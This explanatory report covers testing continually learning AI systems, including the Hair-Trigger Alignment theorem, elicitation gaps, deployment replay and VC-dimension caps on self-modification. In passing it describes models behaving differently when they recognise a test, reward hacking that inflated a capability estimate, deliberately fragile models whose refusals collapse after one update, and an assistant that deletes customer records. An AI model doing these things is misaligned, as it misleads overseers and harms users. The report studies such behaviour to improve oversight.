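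Copies of one system diverge with use, so some users' instances have capabilities that others lack. A benchmark score may not show the difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat stored facts (such as a memorised access key), tools and permissions separately from a system's general profile, because these matter in specific situations and a broad score does not reflect them.

Other capabilities arise only when skills are combined, as happened with the script that rebuilt databases and the skill that copied a customer's configuration. Testers who examine each skill separately can miss these capabilities. Finally, a system may perform worse in a test than it could. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers current tests of covert capabilities weak, partly because models can probably recognise them as tests.

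### How an evaluation expires

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, that adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, has little ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users object to its refusals, often with good reason, and it learns to refuse less. It may also come to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. If so, the operator could not regain an accurate picture of CodeBot just by repeating the original evaluation.

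The Initiative says such an evaluation has a "half-life". Confidence in the result should indeed fall as updates accumulate, but nobody has measured a half-life for a learning system, and the decline may not be smooth. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed collapsed only after round 60, so the results of a test at round 50 would have held for ten rounds and then been badly wrong.

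Safety decisions often rest on findings that the assistant cannot do something. Such a finding becomes false as soon as the assistant learns how, while a finding of ability stays true unless the assistant forgets. It would be better for findings of inability to expire after a set number and kind of updates than on a calendar date, although how often to re-test also depends on how fast the operator lets the system change.

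### What testing cannot establish about the next update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box testing before release, however thorough, cannot guarantee that the results will still hold after even one small update. In black-box testing, the tester sends inputs and examines outputs without looking at the weights.

Their definitions start with a set *O* of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model should not give in response. A model *f* is aligned, in this narrow sense, if

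*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *O*

Let *V* be the data for an update. One step of training changes the weights *θ* to

*θ*⁺ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*)

where *L* measures the model's error on *V*, ∇*L* gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *α* is the size of the step. The model is robust to *V* if it stays aligned after this step, whatever the step size.

The theorem holds for any non-empty *O* and *V*, subject to technical conditions. It shows that a model can be aligned without being robust, and that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

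The reason is that models with different weights can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. A toy model with two weights, *f*(*x*) = *a* × *b* × *x*, shows this. Model A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and model B has *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.25. Both return their input unchanged, so no one can tell them apart by their outputs. Suppose each is trained for one step on a single example with input 1 and correct answer 2, using half the squared error as *L* and a step size of 0.1. Each weight grows by 0.1 times the other one. Model A's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, so its output for the same input is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Model B's become 4.025 and 0.65, so its output is about 2.62.

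The full proof covers a network that ends in two linear layers and is trained on squared error, though Bakman and colleagues expect it to extend to other error measures. It assumes that the model makes some error on the update data, and that the update is related to the forbidden input but not perfectly aligned with it. Under these conditions, a robust model has a fragile counterpart whose answers match its own to any chosen precision. The proof does not show that such counterparts are common, or that any particular model is one.

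To find out whether real language models can be this fragile, Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They tested each version before and after training it for one step on 32 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. The tests used AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, and private facts about invented authors.

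| Model | Safe answers on AdvBench | Correct trivia answers | Score for revealing private facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0 → 0 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0 → 1 |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 0.125 → 0.150 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0 → 1 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original, so a buyer choosing by AdvBench score would have picked the wrong one.

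The effect depended on the update. When the training step used school maths problems instead, the fragile Llama model still gave safe answers to 92.3 per cent of the AdvBench requests and the fragile Mistral model to 85.3 per cent, and neither revealed the private facts. With a step a tenth of the size, the researchers could not produce the effect. They do not claim that ordinary training creates such models, and they leave open whether milder versions occur naturally. Unlike the twins in the theorem, the fragile language models did not give exactly the same answers as the originals, so enough testing might have told them apart.

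### From alignment to capability

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* concerns forbidden behaviour. The formal part of its argument also applies to capability, because the set *O* can contain any input-output pairs, including correct answers to dangerous technical questions. In that case, no black-box test of today's model can rule out that one update will make it give those answers.

The experiments carry over less well. The private facts are the nearest case, because a model that had revealed none of them could suddenly supply them all. But a fact is a short output, whereas breaking into a network takes a long series of correct actions, each adapted to the result of the last. No experiment showed that kind of skill emerging from one training step. The private facts were also already latent in the weights. A naturally trained model seems unlikely to contain a complete, complex skill that stays latent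 until a small update unlocks it, although the theorem does not exclude this.

The theorem also covers only weight updates made by gradient descent, so it doesn't apply to a saved skill or a new permission. And it limits only what testers can learn *before* an update. They can still test the model afterwards, and if they have the weights, they can apply a trial update to a copy and test that. The software firm retrains its assistant every week, and a good result for one checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

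### How much depends on the tester

Testing every checkpoint helps only if the tests bring out what the system can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capabilities testers bring out and those a fuller effort would bring out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces the concern to work from 2024. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, observed that tools and supporting software often let models complete tasks they had failed without them. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that on some tasks the choice of elicitation method mattered much more than the version of the model.

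Those findings concern models that are now several generations old. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide more recent evidence in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow. The harness summarised earlier steps when the context window filled up, and the models could submit an answer repeatedly. The gains below are averages across the six models.

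| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

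The gains in programming are small partly because the starting limits were already high. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results on the two programming benchmarks by about 25 per cent. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems. The average gain was about one and a half problems, and it varied greatly between models.

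Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6.4 to 17.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 when the harness reported whether each answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct. That makes more sense for a cyberattack, where the attacker can see what worked, than for medical advice. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

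In cybersecurity, larger token limits also made models appear to improve faster. AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to complete it, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. For one model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger limit, because newer models made better use of it. If scores are still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats the result as a lower bound.

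Giving a model more tokens does not reveal its limits when the tasks are too easy. AISI reports that, with only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in this set, which take a person up to 12 hours. Testers need longer tasks to find these models' limits.

Measurements can also overstate capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recounts how METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or scoring through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

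### Separating growth from better testing

For a system that keeps changing, the elicitation gap creates a further problem. Suppose the firm tests its assistant in March with a limit of 1 million tokens and in September with 10 million, and the score rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The rise could come from six months of updates, from the larger limit, or from both. To separate them, the firm needs a working copy of the March version, its approved baseline, and has to run both versions under both limits. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

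| Version | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March baseline | 40% | 52% |
| September version | 43% | 60% |

The larger limit alone raises the unchanged baseline by 12 points, from 40 to 52 per cent. The updates add 3 points under the small limit and 8 under the large one. A firm that kept the old limit for consistency would therefore have seen less than half of the growth.

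A saved skill can also have the same effect as a better prompt from a tester. If the March baseline reached 60 per cent once testers gave it well-written instructions, the updates might have added no capability in the strict sense. They would still matter, because users who don't know how to write such instructions could now use the ability.

Both versions should do the same tasks, since this removes much of the chance variation. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, only the new version solves 18 and only the old version solves 6. The new version is ahead by 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is √(24 − 12²/200)/200, or about 2.4 points. If each version had solved about half of its own separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the same 6-point lead could easily be luck.

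The firm could take its tasks from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this to predict misbehaviour, not capability. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time.

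The size of the change was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the worst prediction was for a form of reward hacking that the researchers expected in 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better overall than guessing that nothing would change.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, compared the results with its live behaviour, and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and real use. Tools are particularly hard to replay because their results depend on files and databases that may have changed since the conversation. A coding assistant uses such tools in nearly every session, so the firm would have to save the state of the code along with each conversation. It would also have to replay the conversations with the old version of the assistant first, to see how accurate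 the method is.

### Sampling the instances in use

A single test copy cannot reveal what one developer's instance has learned from its own notes, so the firm also has to copy and test instances that are in use. The difficulty is how many. Suppose 2 of the 200 developers' instances have acquired an unwanted ability. A random sample of 20 has only a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

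1 − (180 × 179)/(200 × 199) = 0.19

To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the firm would have to test 155 instances. If the ability had spread to 20 instances, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 89 per cent of the time. The test must also be able to detect the ability in an instance that has it.

Random sampling therefore detects common changes well but often misses rare ones. The firm can improve its chances of finding these by adding instances with unusually wide permissions, many recent updates or rare combinations of skills. It should exclude these additions when estimating how common an ability is, because it chose them for being unusual. Before testing any copy, engineers need to replace its live credentials with equivalent ones for a test environment, because a test with live credentials could cause real damage.

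### Testing where the system could go

Sampling can reveal how instances have changed, but some changes can do harm if they are discovered late. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory sandboxes, in which evaluators put many copies of a system through long series of simulated sessions before release. The evaluators can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals, they switch off learning, test each copy's capabilities and tendencies, then let it continue.

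The results show which paths lead to problems and how often. Operators can also use them to train a predictive monitor, a model that uses a system's current state and expected inputs to forecast what it will be able to do later. A useful monitor would report how uncertain each forecast is and warn when a system is becoming hard to predict.

One obstacle is making test memories realistic. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws on an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen that evaluators may be able to produce a memory store of the right size, but not the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use. For example, an agent's note from June may make sense only because of a mistake in April and a correction in May. Testing copies of the deployed system at intervals avoids this problem but costs far more.

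Forecasts may also fail because small differences between instances grow. If a difference doubled every week, it would be 1,024 times as large after ten weeks, and measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend useful forecasts by only one week. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this kind of chaos plausible for learning systems but have no measurements of it. They also warn that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, and that sandbox runs may all lead to a harmless pattern while a rare series of inputs leads to another. Sandbox runs can therefore reveal a harmful pattern, but no number of them can prove that none exists.

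They propose starting with today's systems, finding out how serious these problems are, and then designing systems that are easier to predict. For instance, a system might pause its learning when the monitor can no longer predict how it will change. Existing benchmarks of learning within and across sessions cover only narrow situations, so trajectory testing is still mostly a plan.

### When tests become training data

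Operators can respond by testing more often, but a learning system can learn from its tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a continually evaluated model might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

This could happen to the coding assistant in several ways. It might save a solution to a test problem as a skill and reuse it next time. The weekly retraining might include the test sessions, so the new weights fit the test questions. Or the engineers might keep whichever updates score best, which gradually adapts the assistant to the test even if it never stores a question. In the first two cases, the score rises because the assistant has seen the answers. If the assistant learns what a test looks like and behaves differently during tests, the score may stay the same while its behaviour in ordinary use changes.

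Switching off learning during a test, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest, prevents the assistant from saving what it sees. Testing a copy and then deleting it is safer, provided the session logs do not reach the retraining job. With either measure, engineers can still adapt the system to the test through their own choices, so the firm also needs fresh problems that it has not used to select updates.

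### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking some of a model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which features inside a model produced its refusals (50 features, in the example given), software could check whether they were still intact after every batch of updates. This might be quicker than asking thousands of test questions, and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. The theorem of Bakman and colleagues would not apply to this kind of testing, because the tester looks at more than the model's answers.

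The Initiative presents this as a gap in research and offers no experiments to support the idea. Current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers do not yet have mature tools for following a mechanism through millions of updates. The idea is also better suited to tracking known tendencies than to finding new capabilities. Researchers can check whether a known refusal mechanism has survived, but they would not know what to look for if the model had learned something nobody expected. For now, internal checks could at most tell the firm when to run its ordinary tests early.

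### A re-test for the coding assistant

None of these methods covers every kind of unknown capability, but the firm can combine the ones that already work.

1. **Copy the system.** Engineers save the current weights, harness, skills, tools, notes and permissions, and restore the approved baseline beside them. They turn off learning in both copies and connect them only to test servers.
2. **Choose the instances.** They copy 20 developers' instances at random and add those with the widest permissions or the most unusual histories.
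3. **Choose the tasks.** They combine replayed sessions with new, private problems, including abilities that the firm never meant the assistant to have. From the session logs they select skills that have loaded together and test them together.
4. **Run both versions.** The baseline and the current copies do the same tasks several times, with the same tools and token limit.
5. **Try harder.** On the tasks that matter most, testers give both versions better instructions, more attempts and higher token limits until scores stop rising or the money runs out. If scores are still rising, the report calls them a lower bound.
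6. **Read the sessions.** Reviewers look for shortcuts, refusals and faulty tasks, and check what else the assistant did besides solving the problem.
7. **Protect the next test.** Engineers delete the test copies, keep the test sessions out of retraining and retire any problem that has leaked.

When the firm writes up the result, it should follow OpenAI's advice to state the claim under test, the exact system, the harness, the budget and the checks for misleading scores. It should also list the updates the test covered, so that readers can tell which updates came later.

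With 20 instances, 40 tasks and three runs of each, the current version needs 2,400 runs and the baseline 120. At up to 1 million tokens a run, that is as many as 2.5 billion tokens before any testing at the higher limits. The firm can use the higher limits for only a few tasks, and it should choose those by how much harm the ability could do, not by how likely it seems that the assistant has it.

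The procedure could have caught the assistant's habit of rebuilding databases. Testers would ask both versions to fix a failing database test on a server where the configuration file points to a simulated customer's records. Both versions might get the test to pass, but only the current one would delete the records. They would then remove the script from the skill library and run the task again. If the records still disappeared, the habit would be in the model's weights.

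## Setting a cap on what the system can learn

By testing repeatedly, the firm can find out what its assistant can do now. It could also try to limit in advance what the assistant is able to learn, by capping its capacity, the richness of the family of functions it can choose from. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, by Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin of Columbia University, works out when such a cap is necessary. The cap guarantees that an agent which keeps modifying itself can still learn reliably from limited data. It is fairly clear from the mathematics that this guarantee does not cover whether the agent becomes dangerous.

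### Learning from a sample

Suppose the coding assistant must learn to predict whether a proposed code change will break the product. Each possible predictor is a function that takes a change and returns "breaks" or "safe". The learner has a family *H* of such functions and picks one based on *m* past changes and their outcomes. The true error *R*(*h*) of a function *h* is the share of future changes it would get wrong. The learner cannot measure *R*(*h*), only the error of *h* on the *m* past changes.

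A family is PAC learnable (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") if some learning procedure meets a strict standard. For every tolerance *ε* and every failure probability *δ*, there must be a number of examples that is large enough for the procedure to pick, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a function *ĥ* with

*R*(*ĥ*) ≤ (lowest *R*(*h*) in *H*) + *ε*

If the best function in the family is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and *ε* and *δ* are both 0.05, then in at least 95 of every 100 samples the procedure has to find a function with at most 15 per cent error. The same number of examples has to suffice wherever the data come from, so the standard is called distribution-free. But the examples must be drawn independently from one source, and future cases must come from the same source.

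Whether a family meets the standard depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A family *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of answering yes or no on them, it contains a function that gives those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

The class of rules of the form "a change breaks the product if it touches at least *k* lines" has a VC dimension of 1, although it contains infinitely many rules. For a single change, one value of *k* marks it as breaking and another marks it as safe. But for two changes, no value of *k* marks the smaller one as breaking and the larger one as safe.

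A family with a high VC dimension can fit accidents in the data as easily as real patterns. A standard result puts a number on this. If a family has VC dimension *K* and someone measures error on *n* examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the measured error and the true error differ, for every function in the family at once, by no more than

*ε* = *c* √((*K* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*)

where *c* is a constant. (Some versions include further logarithmic terms.)

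### Five kinds of self-modification

In ordinary learning theory, the family is fixed before learning starts. A self-modifying agent may change it while it learns, so the paper sorts modifications into five kinds, which it calls axes.

| Axis | What changes | Possible example in the coding assistant | Effect on the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the system learns | A new schedule for the weekly retraining | Usually none |
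| Representational | What the system can express | A larger store of notes to search | Enlarges it |
| Architectural | How information flows between parts | A new component that chooses tools | Depends on what the new structure can express |
| Substrate | The machine and its memory | A move to different hardware | None, unless it changes what the system can compute |
| Metacognitive | Which modifications the system considers and accepts | A stricter rule for saving skills | Filters what the system can reach |

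A better training algorithm cannot make a family learnable if it is too rich, because the algorithm only changes how the learner searches that family. The substrate, however, can make a learnable family unlearnable. A learner with a fixed number of internal states cannot reliably learn even the line-counting rule if changes can be of any size. With enough examples, two samples that require different values of *k* will leave it in the same state, so it will give the same answers after both.

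### The boundary

The agent in the theory calculates a score, called its utility, from the evidence it has. It adopts a modification if it can prove that doing so would immediately raise the score. The proof requirement comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Real agents rely on test results instead, but the argument depends only on which modifications an agent's rule would allow.

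The agent could follow this rule along many different paths from its first version. The paper calls the union of all the function families on these paths the policy-reachable family, *G*. Its main theorem is that distribution-free PAC learnability survives self-modification if and only if *G* has a finite VC dimension.

To prove the "if" part, suppose the VC dimension of *G* is at most *K*. The formula for *ε* then applies to all of *G*. Every family the agent passes through lies inside *G*, so measured errors stay close to true errors at every stage, regardless of the order of the modifications. With *c* = 1, *K* = 10 and *δ* = 0.05, about 21,000 examples are enough for the function with the lowest measured error to have a true error within 5 percentage points of the best available function's.

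To prove the "only if" part, suppose that *G* has an infinite VC dimension and the agent has 500 examples. *G* then shatters some set of 1,000 inputs. Let each of these inputs be equally likely, and let coin flips decide the correct answers. At least 500 inputs are missing from the sample, and the examples contain no information about their answers, because *G* contains a function for every combination of answers. Any procedure will get half of the missing inputs wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 25 per cent, while some function in *G* makes no errors at all. Collecting more examples does not help, since *G* also shatters a set twice as large as the new sample.

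The cap has to apply to the union of all the versions an agent could reach, not just to each version separately. Suppose an agent holds only one function at a time, so that every version has a VC dimension of 0. If its modifications can take it to any function, the union still has an infinite VC dimension. An operator therefore can't establish that the cap holds by inspecting the current version, and has to know which modifications the agent's acceptance rule would allow.

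An agent that loses PAC learnability loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it encounters. Learning theory also has weaker guarantees for some families of infinite VC dimension, in which the number of examples needed depends on which function is correct.

### A learner that keeps adding terms

The paper illustrates the boundary with a learner that classifies numbers *x* between −1 and 1. The learner answers yes when the polynomial *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + … + *w_d* *x^d* is positive. It may switch between a few training algorithms, which doesn't change the family of classifiers it can choose from, and it may raise the degree *d* by one whenever this raises its utility. A polynomial of degree *d* changes sign at most *d* times, and the family has VC dimension *d* + 1.

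A hypothetical example shows how each step can look like progress. Suppose the correct answer is yes for positive numbers, but 10 per cent of all recorded answers are wrong. The learner has 20 examples, and the two wrong ones are the lowest and the highest. Its utility is its accuracy on these examples. Each new degree allows one more change of sign, which the learner uses to fit one of the wrong answers. It then misjudges the numbers around that example, about 5 per cent of the range.

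| Degree | VC dimension | Error on the 20 examples | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 18% |

In the misjudged part of the range, the learner matches the record only when the record is wrong, so its error there is 90 per cent. At degree 2, the total error is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14 per cent.

The learner stops raising the degree at 3, where it classifies every example correctly. When more examples arrive, it misclassifies some of them and starts raising the degree again. No degree is certain to be the last, so the reachable family includes polynomials of every degree and its VC dimension is infinite. If the operator forbids degrees above 9, the VC dimension cannot exceed 10 and the guarantee holds again.

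### The Two-Gate rule

The paper turns this into a rule for accepting modifications, which it calls Two-Gate. The learner must pass both of these checks:

1. **Validation.** On *n* separate examples, the new version's measured error is lower than the old version's by at least 2*ε* + *τ*.
2. **Capacity.** The new version's family lies inside a larger family that the operator fixed beforehand, with VC dimension at most *K*.

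Here *τ* is the smallest real improvement the operator will accept, and the term 2*ε* allows for each measurement being off by up to *ε*. Suppose *ε* is 3.6 points, *τ* is 1 point and the old version's measured error is 20 per cent. Its true error could be as low as 16.4 per cent. To pass, the new version needs a measured error of at most 11.8 per cent, so its true error is at most 15.4 per cent, which is 1 point lower even in the worst case.

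The required gain grows quickly with *K*. The figures below assume 10,000 validation examples, a 5 per cent chance that the formula fails, *τ* = 0.01 and *c* = 1. This value of *c* is generous, because proofs usually need a larger constant.

| *K* | *ε* (points) | Required gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | 31.7 | 64.3 |

With *K* = 1,000, the gate would reject a system even if its error rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. The operator would need about 770,000 validation examples to bring the required gain back down to 8.2 points.

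The rule is this demanding because *ε* covers every function in the capped family at once. The agent can therefore test any number of candidates on the same validation examples, even choosing each one based on earlier results. An operator who checks only the few candidates proposed can accept much smaller gains, but then needs an error budget for the series of tests.

Two-Gate also limits how many modifications the agent can adopt. Each accepted one lowers the true error by at least *τ*, and the error cannot fall below the lowest value in the capped family, *R**. From a starting error *R*(*h*₀), the number of accepted modifications is therefore at most

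(*R*(*h*₀) − *R**)/*τ*

If the error starts at 30 per cent and the lowest error in the family is 10 per cent, a *τ* of 1 point allows at most 20 modifications. In practice the number would be smaller, because each accepted modification must also lower the measured error by at least 8.2 points when *K* = 10. A system that starts with a measured error of 30 per cent can therefore accept at most three modifications on one validation set, whereas the coding assistant writes 400 candidate skills a week.

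All of this assumes that the agent cannot rewrite the gate. It also assumes that, within each family, the learner finds the function with the lowest error on its training examples, which ordinary neural-network training does not guarantee. Under these conditions, the final version is close to the best function in its last family but may be far from the best function in the larger family that the operator fixed.

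The paper has a separate result for an agent that changes only its training algorithm. It limits the sum *M* of all the step sizes in training. For suitably smooth error measures, the expected gap between the error on new data and on the training data is at most

(2*LG*/*m*) × *M* × *e*^(*βM*)

where *L*, *G* and *β* describe how sharply the error responds to the weights. If all three equal 1 and there are 10,000 examples, *M* = 1 keeps the gap below 0.1 points and *M* = 5 keeps it below about 15. At *M* = 10 the formula gives 4,400 points, which is no limit at all. The result also excludes agents that choose their step sizes by looking at individual training examples, as a self-tuning system may well do.

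### Capacity and capability

None of these results depends on what the functions do. The VC dimension measures the variety of answer patterns a family can produce, and even a very small family can contain a dangerous function. Suppose a system can switch between exactly two versions, one harmless and one expert at breaking into networks. A family needs at least four functions to shatter two inputs, so this one has a VC dimension of at most 1. In general, a family of *N* functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ *N*, so a thousand versions give at most 9, however capable each one is.

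Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained an adapter of 13 numbers for a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights, and the model reached 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On harder maths tests, adapters with a thousandth of the usual number of trained weights kept 90 per cent of the improvement. The results depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Training on examples of correct answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

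The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. There are at most 2²⁰⁸ such adapters, so if everything else stays fixed, the VC dimension of the family (counting each answer as right or wrong) is at most 208. School mathematics doesn't fit in 26 bytes, so most of the skill must have been in the original model already, and skilled testers might have brought some of it out without any training. Capping the size of an update is one of the few ways an operator can get a small *K* with a large model, but an update this small can still greatly change what users get from the system.

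Capacity can also grow without a worrying increase in capability. A table with a million entries, each of which can be yes or no, has a VC dimension of a million, but it is useless if the entries are filled in at random.

### Large neural networks

The cap gives no useful number for a whole language model. One bound on the VC dimension of a simple kind of neural network with *W* weights is proportional to *W* ln *W*. If that applied to a model with 7 billion weights, with all constants set to 1, *K* would be about 160 billion. The operator would need about 650 billion validation examples before Two-Gate could accept even a change from always wrong to always right. Yet models of this size perform well on new data. Researchers often attribute this to implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training process to settle on simple solutions even when the family contains much more complex ones.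 The VC dimension depends only on the family, so it doesn't reflect this tendency.

An earlier version of *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* answers this objection. It grants that a single oversized model may generalise well, but argues that an agent which expands its capacity over hundreds of modifications accumulates a risk that implicit regularisation cannot remove. It suggests that operators could track a stand-in for capacity, such as the number of weights, the size of a searchable text collection or the number of functions in a tool library. The cap would grow with the square root of the amount of training data, so a hundred times as much data would permit ten times the capacity.

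The argument about accumulation is reasonable, but there was little evidence for it. In a simulation like the polynomial example, with 150 training examples and 35 per cent of the labels flipped, a learner under Two-Gate ended with a test error of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for a learner that added degrees whenever its training error did not rise. The cap may have had nothing to do with the difference. The simulation allowed polynomials up to degree 30, which in one variable have a VC dimension of 31, and the cap was also 31. If the simulation used a single variable, the cap could not have rejected any change, and only the validation check could have.

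The simulation also set the constant *c* to 0.10. With *c* = 1 and only 60 validation examples, the paper's formula would have required a gain of over 150 points. So even in a toy problem, the rule worked only with a much smaller margin than the cautious reading of the theory requires.

When an agent changes in several ways at once, the theorems still treat one axis at a time unless someone first defines the combined family. Separate caps on the skill library, the tools and the model would not automatically cap what the three can do together, and the paper's earlier version describes calculating such combined limits as an open problem. The current version adds that the stand-in has to bound the whole union of reachable families, which a count of weights that bounds each version of the system separately does not yet do.

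### When the tasks change

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds for any source of data, but only if that source stays the same. The coding assistant's source changes whenever the firm takes on a new customer or adopts a new programming language. It also changes as the assistant improves, because developers bring it harder jobs.

An accepted update can then do harm without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose an update lowers the error on March's tasks from 20 to 12 per cent. By September, 30 per cent of the tasks are of a new kind, on which the update raises the error from 20 to 50 per cent. The overall error is now 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 50 = 23.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the firm had rejected the update.

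The choice of training data can also break the assumptions. If the weekly retraining keeps only the sessions in which the tests passed, it selects examples by outcome, and the examples no longer represent the firm's work. The paper's assumptions still hold if the firm adds data from the same source or selects data without regard to outcomes. Any other change to the data needs a statistical correction, or the guarantee may fail.

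The paper acknowledges these limits. It presents the fixed source as a baseline and argues that any theory of more realistic self-modification will have to keep control of capacity or replace it with something else. That is a fair position for a theorist, but it gives no figure to an operator whose tasks are changing. The operator can collect a new validation set each month and measure both versions again. This restores the comparison for current tasks, but the limit on the number of modifications also restarts each month, so the total over the years has no limit.

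### Whether safety training can keep up

Wang, Dorchen and Jin have since applied the boundary to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They point out that people's corrections to a system are also a finite sample. If the system's capacity keeps growing but the supply of corrections doesn't, the system may fit the corrections as special cases without changing the rest of its behaviour.

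Suppose the assistant rebuilt a database without checking the address in each of 200 projects, and the firm corrects it every time. An assistant with limited capacity might be able to fit these corrections only by learning a general rule to check the address every time. One with more capacity could learn to check only in those 200 projects. Both would pass a test on those projects.

This describes what a system with a large capacity *could* do, but the theory gives no probability that it will. Current language models have billions of weights, almost certainly far more than the number of safety examples in their training, yet they refuse many harmful requests they have never seen. By the VC measure, they crossed the boundary long ago. Growing capacity may still be a reason to worry, but an operator cannot use the VC dimension to decide when to start worrying.

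Wang and colleagues include a small experiment as an illustration. One learner stopped training when its step sizes added up to 2.40, and another continued to 5.76. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent, but the gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. The same batch of corrections then improved results on held-out cases by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second. The difference in the gap (0.028) is smaller than the reported variation (0.034 to 0.037), as is the difference in improvement (0.0006, against 0.0033 to 0.0039). The researchers also kept the family of functions fixed, so the experiment does not test what happens when capacity grows.

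They also warn of the opposite danger, that a system can simplify itself until it no longer represents a distinction that a correction depends on. If the assistant stopped recording whether a database was live or a test copy, no number of corrections could teach it to treat the two differently. A cap doesn't prevent this, so they propose that the gate also enforce a floor by rejecting any modification that leaves the system too hard to correct.

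An operator can measure this directly, without calculating a VC dimension. The firm could train a copy of the assistant on 50 corrected sessions and test how much its behaviour improves on 50 similar sessions it has not seen. If it repeated the test every month and the improvement kept shrinking, the firm would have reason to stop updating the assistant before corrections stopped working.

### Where the firm could use a cap

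A capacity cap works best on a small part of the system with a known list of options. The firm might let the assistant tune its own rule for loading skills, choosing among 1,024 settings that engineers wrote down in advance. The VC dimension is then at most 10. For a finite list there is also a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality combined with a count of the options, that needs no unknown constant:

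*ε* = √(ln(2*N*/*δ*)/(2*n*))

With *N* = 1,024 settings, *δ* = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, *ε* is 2.3 points. If *τ* is 1 point, a new setting has to beat the old one by 5.6 points. If the tasks stay the same, the firm can let the assistant search the whole list and rely on the result. The firm should first test the settings for harmful effects, which is feasible for a list but not for everything a model might learn.

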